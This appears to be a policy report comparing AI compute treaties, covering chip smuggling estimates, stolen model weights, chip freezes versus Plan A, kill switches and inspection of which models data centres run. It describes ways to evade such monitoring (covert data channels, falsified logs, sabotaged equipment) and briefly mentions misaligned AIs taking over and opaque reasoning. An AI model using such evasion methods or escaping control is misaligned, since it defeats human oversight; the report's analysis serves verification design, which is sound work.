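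The third figure comes from a fictional scenario, which assumes that at the start of 2029 a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and the world has about 200 million, roughly half of which AI companies use for research and development. The scenario's authors think governments would very likely detect a project of that size, but they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions. They expect better technology, such as reliable lie detectors, to settle the matter by 2040.

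None of these estimates has been tested, and a percentage is of little use for judging the danger unless the total is known. To keep hidden chips below 500,000, inspectors must account for 97.5% of a stock of 20 million, but 99.75% of a stock of 200 million. With 5 billion chips, Plan A's limit for the United States alone in 2032, they would have to account for 99.99%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that verification becomes more demanding as the world builds more chips. One of its staff estimates an around 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal within ten years, or comes close enough to force the other parties to respond.

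### Smuggling under export controls

The best evidence on how chips escape comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, and slightly more than the 615,000 that Elon Musk's AI company used at the time.

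Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. First, it added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. Second, it estimated the size of the Chinese black market from the number of sellers and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both have very wide ranges. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

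Two cases make up most of the alleged total. In the first, American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server company Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The allegations in both cases remain unproven, and Epoch AI says that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Even so, counting the chips revealed a shortage of about 50,000, and no inspection could reveal such a shortage when weights are copied.

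Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the American research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify routes still active in September 2026, including purchases by universities.

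Other estimates are of a similar size, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that estimate to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together, and Epoch AI used the think tank's method for its own market estimate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips.

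NVIDIA's denials of smuggling are weak evidence. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, spent years saying there was no evidence of it. Huang was also lobbying to sell more AI chips to China, and Megaspeed was one of NVIDIA's biggest customers in Southeast Asia.

Even if 3% of the world's chips can slip past a determined government's export controls, the AI Futures Project's median of 0.5% is not necessarily too low, because a treaty with inspectors at factories and data centres should let fewer through. Smuggled chips need not be hidden once they reach China, where selling them is legal and their owners can install them in ordinary data centres. Treaty inspectors would have a good chance of finding them there. Export controls are also weak at monitoring chips. Ansari points out that they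 rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has gone to a third country, but provide no way to do so.

The smuggled chips would still complicate the start of a treaty. If China declared only its legally acquired chips and agreed to a ceiling of 1.5 million, the 660,000 smuggled chips would put it 44% over, possibly without the government's knowledge. American policymakers are increasingly interested in technology that verifies a chip's approximate location, which Tavenner describes as a possible way to detect smuggling. This technology would help a treaty more with future chips than with those already smuggled.

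### Rented chips, consumer devices and secret factories

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow this, with some restrictions on the user and purpose, and its smuggling estimate doesn't include rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents this way. The upper figure mostly reflects a lack of data. American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, and apparently don't tell the public or the US government how much Chinese customers rent.

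The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of the range. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China. If China has 1.12 million legally acquired H100-equivalents and 660,000 smuggled ones, renting even the lowest estimate of 670,000 would bring that share slightly above half. Those rented chips would add 45% to a Chinese ceiling of 1.5 million, so the rule for counting them matters about as much as how well smuggling is prevented.

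Rented chips are at least easier to count than hidden ones. If a treaty required cloud companies to report their customers, its members could count most of the rented computing power within months, without searching for secret buildings.

Consumer devices are a smaller worry for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that even the Chinese government couldn't secretly use enough phones and computers to train a frontier model. The combined computing power of these devices also grows much more slowly than that of AI chips, and at present rates it wouldn't double until the mid-2030s. However, Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis and say more research is needed to determine whether anyone could use those chips to break an agreement.

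Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today for a state to bypass the supply chain by making its own chips in secret, because a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complicated to hide. They expect that to remain true for the next few years. If better algorithms eventually made much simpler chips dangerous, secret factories would become possible, but a factory would still be larger and easier to detect than the data centre that used its chips. Undeclared stocks of existing chips are therefore the more urgent problem.

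### What stolen weights add to hidden chips

Hidden chips are more useful to someone who has stolen a model, because a secret project without the weights must first train its own. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to repeat A's training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, at 40% of the H100's rated speed, and how many copies of the example model the same chips could run as soon as B had the weights.

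| Hidden H100s | Time to train the model from scratch | Copies of the stolen model working at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 5 months | 2 million |
| 500,000 | About a month | 10 million |

Stolen weights give the greatest advantage when the hidden stock is small. With 10,000 hidden chips, a project without stolen weights would probably be obsolete before it finished training, but a thief could immediately run 200,000 copies of a frontier model. A real project would also take longer than the training times suggest, because they leave out the experiments developers do before a final run.

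Stealing the weights also makes the chips easier to hide, because the thief can skip training, the step that would most likely have exposed the project. Training works best on one large, closely connected group of chips, and 100,000 H100s in one place draw about 130 MW, which satellites can usually detect. A thief who only needs to run the model can divide the same chips among 100 sites of 1,000, with separate copies at each. These sites are well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

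How much this helps B depends on what the treaty allows on declared chips. If it limits only the number of chips, B can run the stolen model on all 1.5 million of its declared H100-equivalents, and 100,000 hidden ones add only about 7%. If inspectors also check which models run in declared data centres, the hidden chips may be the only ones where B can safely run the stolen model, which would make them far more useful to B than a 7% increase in chips.

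Stolen weights are less useful to a secret project that wants to keep up with the leading developers. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest of the world uses about 100 million for AI research and development, 200 times as many. If each tenfold increase in computing power makes progress about five times faster, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the secret researchers would progress about 40 times more slowly. They would start level with the developer they stole from but soon fall behind.

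The thieves could catch up again by stealing the next model, which would take no more chips than the first theft. A treaty that holds declared developers at a fixed level would also give the thieves time, because those developers would not pull ahead. Even at a fortieth of the normal speed, a secret project that started with the best permitted model would eventually surpass it.

Leaked methods make hidden chips more useful too. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter considered what would happen if researchers discovered an extremely efficient way to build superhuman AI and both the American and Chinese governments knew of it. Either government could then secretly run many such systems on chips the other hadn't found. Gradual improvements in methods have a similar effect. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, 10,000 hidden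 chips can do after three years what would have taken 270,000 at the start. A hidden stock too small to matter when the treaty began could therefore become dangerous without growing, unless the chips wear out first.

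## The dispute over whether to hold back chips or software

Leaked methods let a hidden stock of chips do more, so a treaty that allows some AI progress has to settle whether it should come from more chips or better software. The AI Futures Project and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought both took up this question in 2026. Both think software leaks more easily than chips, but they draw opposite conclusions. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the stock of monitored chips grow but hold back new algorithms. Davidson would freeze the stock of chips, in effect a chip-stock cap, and let algorithms improve slowly.

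### Plan A's case for adding chips

Plan A begins with a halt of about six months in 2029, while governments set up verification. Progress then resumes, mostly through larger training runs on new, monitored chips. Companies may still research new algorithms, but they must publish them, and the participating countries decide which ones are too dangerous to use.

The case for holding back software rather than chips starts with hidden projects. Suppose the declared projects have 20 million chips, a hidden project has 100,000, and both know the same methods. The declared projects then have 200 times as much computing power. If someone finds an algorithm that gets ten times as much out of every chip, and it leaks, the ratio stays at 200 to 1, but the hidden project can now do what used to take a million chips. If the declared projects instead install ten times as many chips, they make the same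 gain without helping the hidden project, and the ratio rises to 2,000 to 1.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that nobody can really uninvent an algorithm. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence already gets much of what American AI companies try to keep secret.

Stopping progress could prevent leaks of new algorithms, but the AI Futures Project thinks a long standstill is dangerous. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander ranks the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, ahead of the risk from hidden chips. Technology would also keep improving until academic hardware could train a dangerous model, after which no inspection system would work. Kokotajlo adds that declared projects can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a hidden one. They can't simply rush, because the hidden project probably steals much of its progress from them.

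Adding chips may also be inherently safer than improving software. Kokotajlo suspects that AI systems are most likely to escape their developers' control when the design changes, and that larger models or more copies of a familiar design add only a little risk. Extra chips would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Today's models write out much of their reasoning as text that people can check. Future models may reason in streams of numbers that nobody can read, sometimes called "neuralese", because it is more efficient. If readable reasoning took ten times as much computation, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could do only a tenth as much work by using it. A developer whose stock grew tenfold within a year or two could use it and still do as much work as before.

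This argument works for chips and algorithms but less well for weights. The gains from a larger training run are stored in the weights, which a thief can copy. A hidden project that stole the best declared model would benefit from millions of chips it never owned, although a larger model would take more chips to run.

Plan A therefore depends on guarding weights much better than companies do now. Alexander describes data centres with outside connections so slow that copying the weights over the network would take decades. If copying a one-terabyte model took 20 years, the connection would carry about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens of text per second. That might be enough for a closed research site, but a site with millions of customers would need a faster connection and another way to protect the weights.

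It is also unclear whether governments could hold back algorithms. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its model more pleasant to use. Some academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow algorithms by more than a factor of two, and is much more confident that governments could control chips and factories.

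Another participant reports that Romeo Dean, who worked on Plan A, accepts that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. Publication reduces the reward for inventing new algorithms, but not enough.

### What a larger stock does if the deal fails

Davidson compares Plan A's new chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. The AI Futures Project expects the world's computing power to grow about fivefold (10<sup>0.7</sup>) each year from 2030 to 2033. That is a factor of 10<sup>2.1</sup> over three years, which Forethought rounds to 100. Slower growth then multiplies computing power by about another 100 by 2040.

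By the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times the computing power makes AI-driven progress about five times faster, *k* times as much speeds up an intelligence explosion by a factor of

5<sup>log<sub>10</sub> *k*</sup>.

| Year the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
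| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

The 2040 figure relies on extrapolating the fivefold rule a long way. Some training and testing steps have to be done in sequence, however many chips a company has. Even at the 2033 figure, governments would have very little time to react.

The prospect of such a fast explosion could also make the deal less stable. A single secret project might get decisively ahead within days, so anyone who feared that a rival would cheat would be tempted to cheat first. More companies and countries would have enough chips to try, and they could start using published but forbidden algorithms almost at once.

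How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone, making it faster does little further harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, building 100 times as many chips could create the danger that the treaty exists to prevent. Estimates of how much researchers need large experiments conflict, so both possibilities remain open.

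### Freezing chips instead

Davidson would instead ban new AI chips and factories and let capabilities rise slowly through software. If the deal failed, companies would have to build factories and data centres before they could use more chips. Kokotajlo agrees this would take a long time, which governments could use to negotiate again. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thinks heavily restricting the supply of chips could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years.

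Davidson concedes that software progress would probably leak to hidden projects and suggests partial remedies. Companies could improve their security and favour algorithms that work only at large scale. They could also design software and chips together, so that the best software would run badly on a hidden project's chips.

Large-scale algorithms would probably be useless to someone with a few hundred chips, but perhaps not to a state with 100,000. Joint design has a different problem under a freeze on new chips, because the hidden chips are the same types as the declared ones and software that suits one stock will suit the other. Joint design would work better if the treaty let companies replace worn-out chips with a new design. Stolen weights might then also run slowly on the old chips.

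A freeze on chips wouldn't necessarily keep software progress slow, either. According to *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, governments could enforce a ban on computation-heavy AI research with declarations and physical inspections, without seeing anyone's algorithms. Inspectors could check a chip freeze in much the same way. But Davidson wants software to advance at a controlled pace, and a frozen stock of 20 million chips would still allow a lot of research. Regulators would have to understand that research to control its pace, as they would under Plan A.

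Each side claims that its plan is easier to reverse. Kokotajlo argues that people can destroy chips but can't forget an algorithm. Davidson replies that governments can easily end a freeze, though building the chips takes time, whereas imposing one after a period of growth means destroying enormously valuable data centres and factories. He would start with the freeze because governments will learn much more about verification and hidden projects over time.

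Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours he would also be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres.

### Disabling each other's data centres

Plan A guards against the dangers of a large chip stock through "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapses, each power can disable the chips that the other has installed since the deal began. One method is a kill switch. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China, and Chinese chips would likewise need messages from the United States.

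The other method, from Plan A, is to put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within the rival's reach. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, since politicians may suspect that someone could hack the switches. He prefers sites abroad because Chinese missiles aimed at data centres just outside Washington could start a world war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a more general form of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. In Plan A, by contrast, the rivals agree on the means beforehand.

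The host countries might refuse. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada as a soft target. Kokotajlo would look for another host and expects several countries to want the money and influence.

Davidson raises three more serious problems: slow detection, slow action and unwillingness to act. After a 25-fold speed-up, three days of undetected cheating would yield as much progress as 75 days at the original pace. After a 625-fold speed-up, the explosion would already be over. The cheat could also sabotage the monitoring equipment, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AIs. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere train their models to refuse such work.

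To address slow detection, Kokotajlo proposes publishing logs from research data centres as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments can check them immediately. This would be a good way to catch a company that was openly doing something reckless, but it would work less well against a state that had learned to falsify the logs.

Once a government detects cheating, it has to act within days or even hours. By then the cheat may have disabled the kill switches, disrupted the other side's forces and flown in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each owner's military out of the whole area. A third AI power would make enforcement harder. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States couldn't disable them all without China's help, and China and Europe might cheat together.

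Davidson worries most that governments would be unwilling to punish a cheat at all. Fear of retaliation, which discourages the first attack in nuclear deterrence, would discourage the punishment under Plan A. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

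China would also end up relatively weaker. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States has 80% of these stored chips and China has 8%. If China destroyed everything else, it would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much.

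Kokotajlo wants the cost of destroying chips to be high, because otherwise governments might threaten each other's data centres over a tariff. He expects them to use ordinary diplomatic pressure against moderately worrying projects and to destroy chips only to prevent something worse than economic ruin. He admits that this might fail. For example, an American president might approve a rush to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, because of a safety argument that other governments only half believed. Those governments might then not dare to stop it. Kokotajlo still thinks this would be better than no deal, because researchers would have had several more years to study the risks.

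A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing, but gives them no procedure for deciding how to respond. In a crisis, they would have to settle the hard cases by bargaining, with very little time. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. That would remove human hesitation, but a single false alarm could wreck much of the world economy.

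Even destroying the data centres would leave the trained models behind. A cheat could keep copying its newest weights and methods elsewhere until then, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. Anyone who had stolen weights earlier would still have them. The chips in cold storage could run these models immediately, though the larger the model, the fewer copies they could run.

If the deal collapsed in 2033 and the world lost 99% of its chips, research would go 25 times more slowly by the fivefold rule. But it would continue from the models of 2033, not those of 2030, so destroying the chips would undo the growth in computing power but not in capability. Copied weights would also survive the collapse of a freeze, but there would be no large new stock of chips to run them on.

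### Hidden chips against a small legal stock

Some people would go further than a freeze. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* argues for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, to avoid mass surveillance and AI-assisted bioterrorism. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories and their equipment, and estimates that rebuilding everything and retraining leading models would take 10 to 20 years.

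The main reply is that hidden chips matter more when there are few legal ones. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain a lot if everyone else had given up their chips.

The table compares 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents with four legal stocks. The stock of 20 million is the recent world total in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the stock of one million illustrates what might remain after governments dismantled most of it. The last column applies the fivefold rule and assumes that both sides use all their chips for research and know the same methods.

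| Legal stock (H100-equivalents) | Legal chips for each hidden chip | How much more slowly the hidden project advances |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion (Plan A's US limit for 2032) | 50,000 | About 1,900 times |
| 200 million (world total in 2029 in Plan A's scenario) | 2,000 | About 200 times |
| 20 million | 200 | About 40 times |
| 1 million | 10 | 5 times |

In practice the declared projects wouldn't go at full speed, because the treaty exists to slow them down. Much of the advantage of a large legal stock of chips is that its owners could speed up if they discovered a rival with hidden chips. But they could speed up just as easily if the deal collapsed, which is what Davidson fears.

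A small legal stock doesn't make the hidden chips any faster. Kokotajlo argues that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared projects could do it in a few months at most. At 200 to 1, the fivefold rule gives about 18 days. People who worry about small hidden projects should worry even more about the large legal ones, which strengthens the case for both a freeze and a treaty.

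The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry doubts that hidden chips would pose much of a threat. Governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories might not want a secret project, and spies would probably find one (the commenter puts the chance above 70%). Another participant disagrees about the motive, arguing that each government would still gain power by secretly building a better AI than its rival's.

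The strongest argument for the proposal may be that a secret AI would have little to work with in a world with few chips or robots. Under Plan A, it could try to seize a few per cent of the enormous legal stock of chips, along with the accompanying robots. Stolen weights are also more dangerous where a thief can find more chips to run them on.

A hidden stock should also shrink over time. Chips wear out, and a commenter in another discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan notes that owners might sell hidden chips to a buy-back programme and that new staff might expose them. If AI development restarted decades later with few chips in the world, the shortage would limit its speed more dependably than an agreement to destroy data centres would. But the treaty would also have to restrain chip factories and research into better chips, or companies could quickly build a much faster stock once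 it ended.

### Civilian use, safety work and national shares

A ceiling on chips would also reduce AI's economic benefits. Plan A's dividend for citizens rises with computing power. *Introducing Plan A* forecasts a dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These forecasts are extremely speculative, but the AI Futures Project clearly sees chips as a main source of future wealth. Kokotajlo doubts that software alone could produce the same growth without much more capable, and therefore riskier, AI.

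A freeze would still leave existing chips in use, and better software would get more work out of them. Kokotajlo himself expects that even today's AI, with no further improvement, would change society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. The limit also doesn't need to cover ordinary computers, as *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues.

Investors might lose heavily under any of these plans. The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip industry expects that just announcing Plan A would cause a market crash 30–50% as large as the one dismantling would cause.

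Safety research needs chips too. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about role-playing exercises in which the players restricted computing power severely without checking what people used it for. Few researchers could work with the AIs, and after several years they had learned little about making them safe. A new government then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. This happened in roughly two of about ten exercises based on Plan A. The exercises show what the players found plausible, but they are weak evidence of how real governments would act.

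Davidson accepts that chips help with safety and calls this a big advantage of Plan A. But he thinks developers will eventually have to learn to control AIs with unreadable reasoning anyway, and that they could do so with help from weaker AIs that are easier to check. A treaty could reserve part of a capped stock of chips for safety research, although inspectors would then have to tell that research apart from work that makes models more capable.

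Each country's share of computing power may be the hardest problem for a freeze, since China has little reason to accept one while it expects to catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, all Chinese companies together owned less AI computing power at the end of 2025 than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. Plan A would let China's share rise to 20% by 2040 and give China access to everyone's published algorithms. Davidson worries that this would leave China much better placed to win a race if the deal failed, and wants a version that does more to preserve the present balance, as a freeze would.

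## Treaties that combine chip limits with training limits

Several published treaty plans combine limits on training runs with limits on chips. Depending on the plan, the chip limits cover where chips may be, how fast one group of chips may run, or which models the chips may run. If model weights are stolen, these differences matter more than the exact training thresholds.

### MIRI's monitored sites

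The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and enforces the ban by controlling where chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a facility declared to the inspectorate. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job.

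Each state then gives the inspectorate a register of these chips, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers where available, and updates it at least every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. If the inspectorate thinks a state has too many sites to monitor, it can require the state to combine them.

Owners keep their chips. Large data centres stay where they are, but the owner of a small group of chips may have to move them to a larger centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips remotely.

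The draft sets no ceiling on the number of chips at these sites. Its Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, may limit annual production so that no state can build up a large stock and then leave the treaty. But the council acts only by consensus, so a member that had stolen a powerful model and wanted more chips to run it could block the limit.

The draft also allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, with less physical access for foreign inspectors. This makes the agreement easier for governments to accept, but a state would probably run a stolen model at one of these sites.

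Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in place shortens the time a state would need to build superintelligence after breaking the agreement. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments instead dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them. They propose leaving the chips in place because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep using existing AI.

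### Speed limits in the plans of Miotti and Aguirre

Miotti and colleagues would limit the size of training runs and the speed of computing clusters. Aguirre would also limit the size of training runs, and would ban operating any AI model at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, which is about the full rated speed of 101,000 H100s.

The table converts three possible speed limits into numbers of chips. The training times assume that chips run at 40% of their rated speed, and the number of copies assumes 20 per chip, as in the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model.

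| Speed limit | H100s | Copies of the example model | Time to train with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to train with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 1,010 | 20,000 | Nearly 10 months | 79 years |
| 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 10,100 | 200,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 101,000 | 2 million | 3 days | Nearly 10 months |

A cluster limit helps against illegal training because it gives other states time to notice and respond, but it does not limit a state's total chip stock. A country with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run about 15 clusters of 101,000 at once, each with its own copies of a stolen model.

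Aguirre's limit on operating a model is potentially stricter, but its effect depends on whether a state's copies of the model are counted together or separately. If they are counted together, the state may run about two million of them. If they are counted separately, the limit hardly matters, because each copy in the example uses only a twentieth of a chip. A treaty meant to work even if weights are stolen would need to count copies together, and inspectors would have to know which model each data centre was running.

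The two plans also differ in how they would find undeclared chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the plan by Miotti and colleagues includes inspectors, satellite and aerial surveillance, monitoring of electricity use and identity checks on customers who rent chips. Aguirre's plan includes a chip registry, cryptographic proofs of training and limits on connections between chips, but no method of searching for hidden chips. Neither plan limits chip production or requires states to gather their chips in monitored facilities.

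### Plan A's approved models

Plan A would put nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* calls these data centres "whitesites". New chips would go straight there from the factory. The sites would run only models on an approved list, so inspectors would check what the chips do as well as how many there are. The United States and China would also raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate.

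*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by MIRI, includes this kind of check among its design goals. No government uses such a system yet, but the proposed procedure is fairly clear.

Before a data centre may run a model, the developer finalises the weights and the program that runs them, then calculates a hash of each. Altering even one weight changes the hash of the weights. The parties add both hashes to the approved list. Inspectors don't need to see the weights for this.

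While the data centre operates, taps on its cables send the inspectors hashes of all data that enters or leaves each group of racks. The operator stores the data and records which model produced each answer.

Later, the inspectors choose a few answers at random. The operator must produce original data that matches the hashes. The data goes to a sealed room inside the data centre, where computers load the declared model, confirm that its hash is on the list and rerun the request.

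If B used the stolen model and declared it honestly, the model's hash would be missing from the list. If B instead claimed that an approved model had written the answer, repeating the run with that model would give different text.

The repetition has to be exact, or B could blame a mismatch on small rounding errors. Operators therefore need software that does arithmetic in the same order each time, and must record details such as how many requests the chips processed together. This seems practical, since DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use such software in training, and Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of 5%. A faulty chip or a software error could still produce a mismatch, so the parties would need an agreed way to investigate mismatches before accusing anyone of cheating.

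### How soon a stolen model would show up

Suppose inspectors check one answer in a million, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. At 500 tokens per second, an H100 produces an answer every two seconds. Once B has produced about three million illicit answers, there is a 95% chance that inspectors have sampled at least one of them.

| Declared H100s running the stolen model | Answers per second | Time until a 95% chance of sampling one |
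|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 minute |

The check is therefore very good at catching large-scale use, even with a tiny sample, but poor at catching someone who needs only a few answers. If B asks the stolen model ten questions about making a pathogen, inspectors have about one chance in 100,000 of sampling any of the answers. Checking one answer in a thousand would raise this to only about 1%.

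B could also try to send the answers out by routes the taps don't record, such as radio signals or the power lines, or hide them in ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (Cankaya et al.) proposes a gateway that would process outgoing data to remove room for hidden messages. Inspectors could also compare the declared work with what the chips can do, and look more closely at a rack that seems half idle but uses full power.

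A more basic gap is that these checks don't detect a stolen copy of an approved model. If A's model is on the list and B runs an identical copy, the hash and the repeated answer both match, so B passes. To prevent this, the list would also have to specify who may run each model.

B might instead alter the stolen weights and submit them for approval as its own new model. A training ledger would help here if the treaty approved only models that their developers could trace to a declared training run, with snapshots saved along the way. B would then have to invent a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that inspectors had never seen. The ledger can't reveal the theft by itself, but together with a list of approved models it could make the stolen model hard to use openly. This is probably the best reason to combine the two kinds of limit.

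However, the list would need constant updating. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies to catch up with the leading developers under Plan A, and every new version or fine-tuned model would have a new hash. Inspectors would have little time to examine where a model came from unless approvals were slow, which would hold back harmless products.

### Why the check stops at declared chips

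Inspectors can install taps only on cables they know about. A hidden data centre has no taps, no stored record and no sealed room, so its owner can run any model. Inspectors therefore have to find the chips before they can enforce limits on which models run. Small groups of chips that a treaty exempts also lack these safeguards.

Scher and Thiergart argue in their review of verification methods that keeping the weights of powerful models in a few highly secure sites may be the only practical way to monitor inference. If the weights exist nowhere else, all use of the models has to go through those sites, where inspectors can monitor it.

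The argument is convincing for models that have never leaked, but not for models whose weights have been stolen or published. A plan that monitors inference therefore needs strong security around weights, and a limit on hidden chips for when that security fails.

### Theft by a rival with many legal chips

We can compare the plans using three example thefts of the trillion-parameter example model, which took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and fits on 13 H100s. Under the MIRI draft, the model would have to predate the treaty. Monitoring under these treaties would not detect the copying, because it covers chips and training, not the victim's network.

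Suppose first that the thief is a treaty member with 1.5 million declared H100-equivalents and 100,000 hidden ones. The declared chips could run 30 million copies of the model at once.

| Treaty | What inspectors could detect | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap alone | Later large training runs | The size of lawful successor runs | All use of the stolen model |
| Chip-stock cap alone | Declared chips above the ceiling | Copies on declared chips, to 30 million, and the speed of improvement | Which model the chips run |
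| MIRI draft | Large training or post-training on declared chips | Post-training, to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per run | Ordinary use of the model and growth in the number of chips |
| Miotti or Aguirre | Unlicensed large runs and groups of chips above the speed limit | One cluster or one operating model | Use spread over many clusters |
| Plan A | Large-scale use on declared chips | Large-scale use, mostly to hidden chips | Hidden use and a few answers from declared chips |

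The run cap does worst because the rival can use all its chips without training anything. The chip-stock cap keeps the rival from adding chips, so it preserves any advantage the victim has in computing power. But 30 million copies of the model are more than enough for research or cyberattacks.

The MIRI draft would limit large-scale improvement of the stolen model more effectively than its use. Inspectors may ask operators to declare their work and may repeat some of it, so they could discover an unfamiliar model. But the draft allows people to run existing models and doesn't require them to show how they got them. The rival could also keep buying chips unless the council had agreed on a production limit.

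Under Aguirre's plan, whether the rival is acting legally depends on how inspectors count copies. If they count them together, the rival may run about two million, a fifteenth of what its chips could support. Miotti's and Aguirre's plans also require licences for developers or users, which could make the rival's conduct illegal, but licensing does little unless inspectors can check which model is running.

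Plan A restricts this thief the most. If the approved-model check works and the list specifies who may run each model, the rival can safely use the stolen model on a large scale only on its 100,000 hidden chips, which can still run two million copies. The benefit comes mainly from keeping the stolen model off the declared chips, and it shrinks if the rival has hidden more chips than inspectors expect.

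### Theft by a small state

A small state has fewer chips and usually can't make its own. Suppose it has declared 10,000 H100s, enough to run 200,000 copies of a model, and hidden another 100.

| Treaty | What inspectors could detect | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap alone | Later large training runs | The size of lawful successor runs | 200,000 copies at work |
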